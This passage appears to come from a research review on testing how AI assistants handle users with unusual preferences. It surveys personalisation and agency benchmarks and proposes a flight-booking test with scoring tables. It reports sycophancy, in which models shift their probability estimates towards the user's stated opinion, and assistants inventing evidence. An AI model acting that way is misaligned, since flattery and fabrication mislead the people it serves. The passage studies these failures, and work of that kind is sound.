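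The coffee example also shows how common sense can enter an answer key. Claude Opus 5 advised the user with little credit to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop, and the judge marked this wrong. Someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might prefer to wait, though most people would probably take the urn coffee. The preferences in this test are also always genuine, so it can't show whether a model recognises a slip.

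### Finding out what a new user wants

The PrefDisco test gives a model five turns to question a new user. Li and colleagues made its 10,000 cases by combining 100 invented users with problems from ten existing tests, mostly in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. Each user wants the solution explained in a particular way, for example with little jargon or a lot of reassurance.

Every model answered under three conditions: knowing nothing about the person, after asking questions, and with a full list of the person's preferences. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the questions achieved:

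*score = 100 × (after asking − knowing nothing) / (full list − knowing nothing)*

Suppose answers are rated 3.0 out of 5 for how well they suit the person when the model has no information about that person, 3.3 after it asks questions, and 4.5 when it has the full list. The score is then 20. The full-list condition separates failing to find out what someone wants from failing to use that information. Gemma had both problems in the flight task, which an accuracy figure alone would not have shown.

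The scores were often low and sometimes negative, partly because the models asked few questions. Models that asked more tended to score higher (correlation 0.445). But personalising answers made them less accurate. The models solved 65.2% of the problems with no information about the person, 61.8% with the full list, and 60.1% after asking questions.

Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, found a similar effect. They added a relevant preference, such as a wish for concise answers, to factual questions that a model had answered correctly. GPT-4.1 then got 5% of them wrong, and the much smaller Mistral 7B got 26% wrong. A test for atypical users should therefore also check that the assistant still reports fares and arrival times correctly.

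PrefDisco covers how people like things explained but not what they would choose. Its simulated users also answer every question truthfully, and their preferences are never mistakes.

### Accepting odd values and correcting errors

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six ways an assistant can support people's control over their own lives. GPT-4.1 wrote 500 messages for each, and o3 graded the replies. The table gives the average scores of the models tested.

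| What the assistant should do | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the user's values | Puts an odd value ahead of a conventional benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph of information | 39.6% |
| Leave important decisions to the user | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance but not the answer | 33.5% |
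| Keep social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

The messages about values are the most relevant to atypical users. In these, someone who cares deeply about something arbitrary, such as palindromes, must choose between it and an ordinary benefit, such as money. The assistant loses points if it steers them towards the money. Meta's models scored 56.2% on average, xAI's 52.0% and Anthropic's 25.1%, although Anthropic's did best across all six behaviours.

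A high score here doesn't necessarily mean that a model understands unusual values, because a model that simply follows instructions would also do well. Such a model would make a decision for the user if told to. xAI's models scored only 17.8% for leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 59.5% for Anthropic's.

The measured differences between developers may also be out of date. The newest models in the test, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, while 12 older models scored below 10%.

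Sturgeon and colleagues come close to testing whether a model can tell an unusual value from a factual mistake, since they cover both odd values and false claims. But their users state the odd value outright, so a model doesn't have to infer it from behaviour. Odd values and false claims also appear in separate sets of messages, so a model never has to decide which of the two explains a given choice. Each test is also a single message, so it can't show whether an assistant that raises a doubt accepts the user's reply.

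### Separating sycophancy from justified updating

When a user states an opinion and a model moves towards it, the model may be flattering the user or treating the opinion as evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate the two by changing who holds the opinion. They ask a model how likely something is with no opinion in the prompt, with another person's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. If the model shifts more when the opinion is the user's than when it is another person's, they count the extra shift as sycophancy, because only the holder of the opinion has changed.

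Atwell and colleagues also ask the model for the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs and check whether its conclusion follows from them. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a negotiation will end in a deal. It is then shown a friendly message, which it rates as 80% likely if there will be a deal and 40% likely if there won't. By its own numbers, the chance of a deal should rise to 46%. If its actual answer is 50% with no opinion in the prompt, 58% when Anna expects a deal and 70% when the user does, the 12-point difference between the last two answers is sycophancy, and it takes the model further from 46%. If the answer with no opinion in the prompt had been 30%, the same pressure could have brought the model closer to 46% by accident. They saw both effects.

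All the models tested showed some sycophancy. With Claude Haiku 4.5, attributing an opinion to the user instead of another person raised the odds of the favoured outcome by about 7% on average. With the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the increase was about 87%.

The tasks covered how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether they were socially acceptable in a given country. Users have no special knowledge of these matters, as they do of their own tastes. If the traveller says "I like long flights", the assistant should give this more weight than Anna's opinion that the traveller likes them. The method would count this justified trust as sycophancy if it were applied to tastes without adjustment.

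A related measure has the same limit. Wang and colleagues had a language model score how far a personalised answer drifts from a general one towards the user's preferences. This measure makes sense for questions that call for a neutral answer, but a flight recommendation should reflect the user's preferences.

Consistency with Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee good recommendations either. The earlier assistant with the mistaken 0.1% prior followed the rule exactly and still booked the wrong flight for most travellers with three long bookings.

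### A proposed test with matched causes

A test of the whole behaviour could combine parts of these designs. What follows is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

The tester first measures each model's prior by showing it several hundred pairs of flights and asking which flight in each pair it would recommend to a traveller it knows nothing about. Recommendations measure the prior better than the model's stated beliefs, which may not drive its behaviour. A simulated user's distance from the prior is the share of pairs on which the user would choose the flight the model didn't recommend. A user at 10% is close to what that model expects, and a user at 90% is almost the opposite.

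The test should include equal numbers of users at each distance, so that the results for rare tastes are as reliable as those for common ones. Models differ in what they expect, so the tester should also test every model on the same set of users. Otherwise, two models' scores might differ only because their users were different.

The next step is to test matched cases, in which three travellers have each booked the nine-hour flight on three work trips. One likes long flights, one has an employer who pays for only one airline, and one misreads the time zones. The assistant then handles two more trips for each traveller, a work trip for which the traveller orders the long flight again and a holiday for which the traveller leaves the choice to the assistant.

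| Cause of the long bookings | Right flight for the work trip | Right flight for the holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Long | Long |
| Employer's rule | Long | Short |
| Misread time zones | Short | Short |

In half of the cases, the three conversations should be identical word for word. No assistant can tell the causes apart in these cases, so they test whether it recognizes this and asks. The other half should each contain one clue. The traveller who likes long flights might mention having paid for one last summer. The one with the restrictive employer might forward a travel policy, and the one who misreads time zones might mention a dinner invitation for an hour before the flight lands. An assistant that still asks in these cases wastes the traveller's time.

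The wording of a request can accidentally reveal the answer. To check for this, Lu and colleagues gave a language model only the request and the possible replies, and dropped pairs for which it picked the preference-based reply too often. The same check would work here, with a model predicting the cause from the request alone.

The results should include at least four measures:

- *Accuracy by distance* is the share of right bookings at each distance from the model's prior. A model that learns from its users should improve with more bookings at every distance.
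- *Loss from wrong overrides* is what travellers lose when the assistant acts against a choice that reflected what they wanted. The tester should count silent substitutions separately.
- *Loss from wrong deference* is what travellers lose when the assistant follows a choice that was a mistake, or applies it to a trip where the reason for it no longer holds.
- *Questions per useful answer* is the number of questions asked for each answer that turns a wrong booking into a right one. To measure this, the tester runs every case twice, once allowing questions and once not.

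### Scoring three fixed policies

Suppose the test has 600 cases, 100 for each of the three causes on each of the two trips. A right booking scores 1 point, a wrong one scores 0, and each question deducts 0.1. One assistant always repeats the traveller's past choice, one always books the short flight because it is the most likely choice under its prior, and one always asks and gets a truthful and complete answer. The last column adds 11,400 ordinary cases, in which travellers have always booked short flights and want another, so the 600 matched cases make up 5% of the total.

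| Policy | Average score, matched cases | Wrong overrides | Wrong deference | Questions | Average score, all 12,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the past choice | 0.50 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 0.975 |
| Keep to the prior | 0.50 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.975 |
| Always ask | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 600 | 0.90 |

The two policies that never ask have the same average score but make opposite mistakes. The assistant that repeats past choices books the wrong flight for everyone who misread the time zones, and the wrong holiday flights for people whose employer restricted their work trips. The assistant that keeps to its prior fails everyone who likes long flights, and overrides what people with a restrictive employer order for work trips.

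Over all 12,000 cases, the assistant that always asks drops from first place to last. In the matched cases, it asks two questions for every answer that corrects a booking either of the other assistants would have got wrong. When the ordinary cases are included, it asks 40 questions for every such answer. An assistant that asked only after surprising bookings would avoid this and score 0.995 overall, and one that also used the clues would do slightly better.

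As in training, the stakes should vary, so some tickets in the test should be non-refundable.

### Simulated users and model judges

The proposed test uses language models to simulate users, and they are not very good at imitating people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators on *τ*-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for AI agents. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike in style and seldom frustrated or ambiguous, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

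Simulated users are less accurate for some groups than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

Simulators do better when they have information about a real person to imitate. *SimulatorArena* (2025) reports that when simulators were given users' backgrounds and writing styles, their ratings of assistants had a correlation of about 0.7 with people's ratings in mathematics tutoring and document writing. But a simulator could reach that figure even if it imitated a small minority of people badly.

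Atypical users are especially hard to simulate realistically. If a tester asks a language model to invent people who like long flights, it will probably give them the reasons that appear most often in text, such as time to read or watch films. The model under test has learned from similar text, so it may perform better with these invented users than with real atypical users. To limit this, the tester can fix each user's choices with a written reward function, as Qiu and colleagues did, and take the reasons from interviews with people who have unusual tastes. The language model would then write only the users' messages.

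A language model that judges replies can share the expectations of the model it is judging. It may also give higher ratings to replies that only seem personalised. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about them. A judge's rating of how personal the replies were rose from 0.81 to 1.78.

To correct for this, they assign preferences at random, so that each style is equally likely to please or displease a user. If a judge gives every formal reply two extra points, users who like formality add two points to the model's total and users who dislike it subtract two. Spohn and colleagues prove that a model that ignores the user's history then has an expected score of zero, however biased the judge is. Any reliably positive score must come from learning about the user. But random preferences make common sense useless,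 so this method can't show whether a model gives a sensible prior the right weight. The proposed test therefore also needs users with realistic preferences.

Bookings are easier to score than style, because the tester knows which flight each simulated user wants and doesn't need a judge. A judge is still needed to decide, for example, whether a question put pressure on the traveller. Testers should check the judge separately on typical and atypical users, because its average error rate can hide poor performance on atypical users, just as an assistant's average accuracy can. Zhao and colleagues found errors in 5% of the 200 judgements they checked, but such a figure doesn't show which users the errors affected.

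### Real people as the standard

Replacing the judge with a panel of people doesn't fully solve this, since most of them will also prefer the five-hour flight. They may also disagree with each other. When 468 people rated replies for Sturgeon and colleagues, each person's ratings agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The person with the unusual taste is the best judge of whether a recommendation suits it.

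*ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) used this approach with three months of real conversations from two people. Each person picked out the corrections that expressed a lasting standard and decided which of their later tasks it should apply to. One had told an assistant to analyse a product by who uses it and how, and six weeks later asked about a different product without repeating the instruction. Given the relevant earlier conversation, three models followed such standards better, by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but the share of answers with invented evidence rose from 5.8% to 10.1%. The study had only two participants, one of them an author, so its results are weak evidence about other people, but the method would suit a larger study of atypical users.

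Testing with real users also reveals faults that simulations miss. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that models given real conversations inferred users' traits unreliably, treated too many of those traits as relevant, and often wrote replies that people did not prefer.

But people are an imperfect standard, because their choices often contradict what they say they want. If a tester compared an assistant's recommendations with the stated preferences of Qiu and colleagues' participants, an assistant that predicted every choice they made would score only 60%, while one that ignored the choices and read the statements could score 100%.

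A study with real travellers should therefore record what people say they want, what they choose, and what they choose some weeks later with fares and arrival times clearly displayed. If all three agree, the tester can be fairly confident about which flight is right. If someone says they prefer short flights but keeps choosing long ones even when shown the fares and times, the choices are probably the better guide. If the choices keep changing, the tester can't tell which booking is right and should score only whether the assistant asked the traveller what they wanted.
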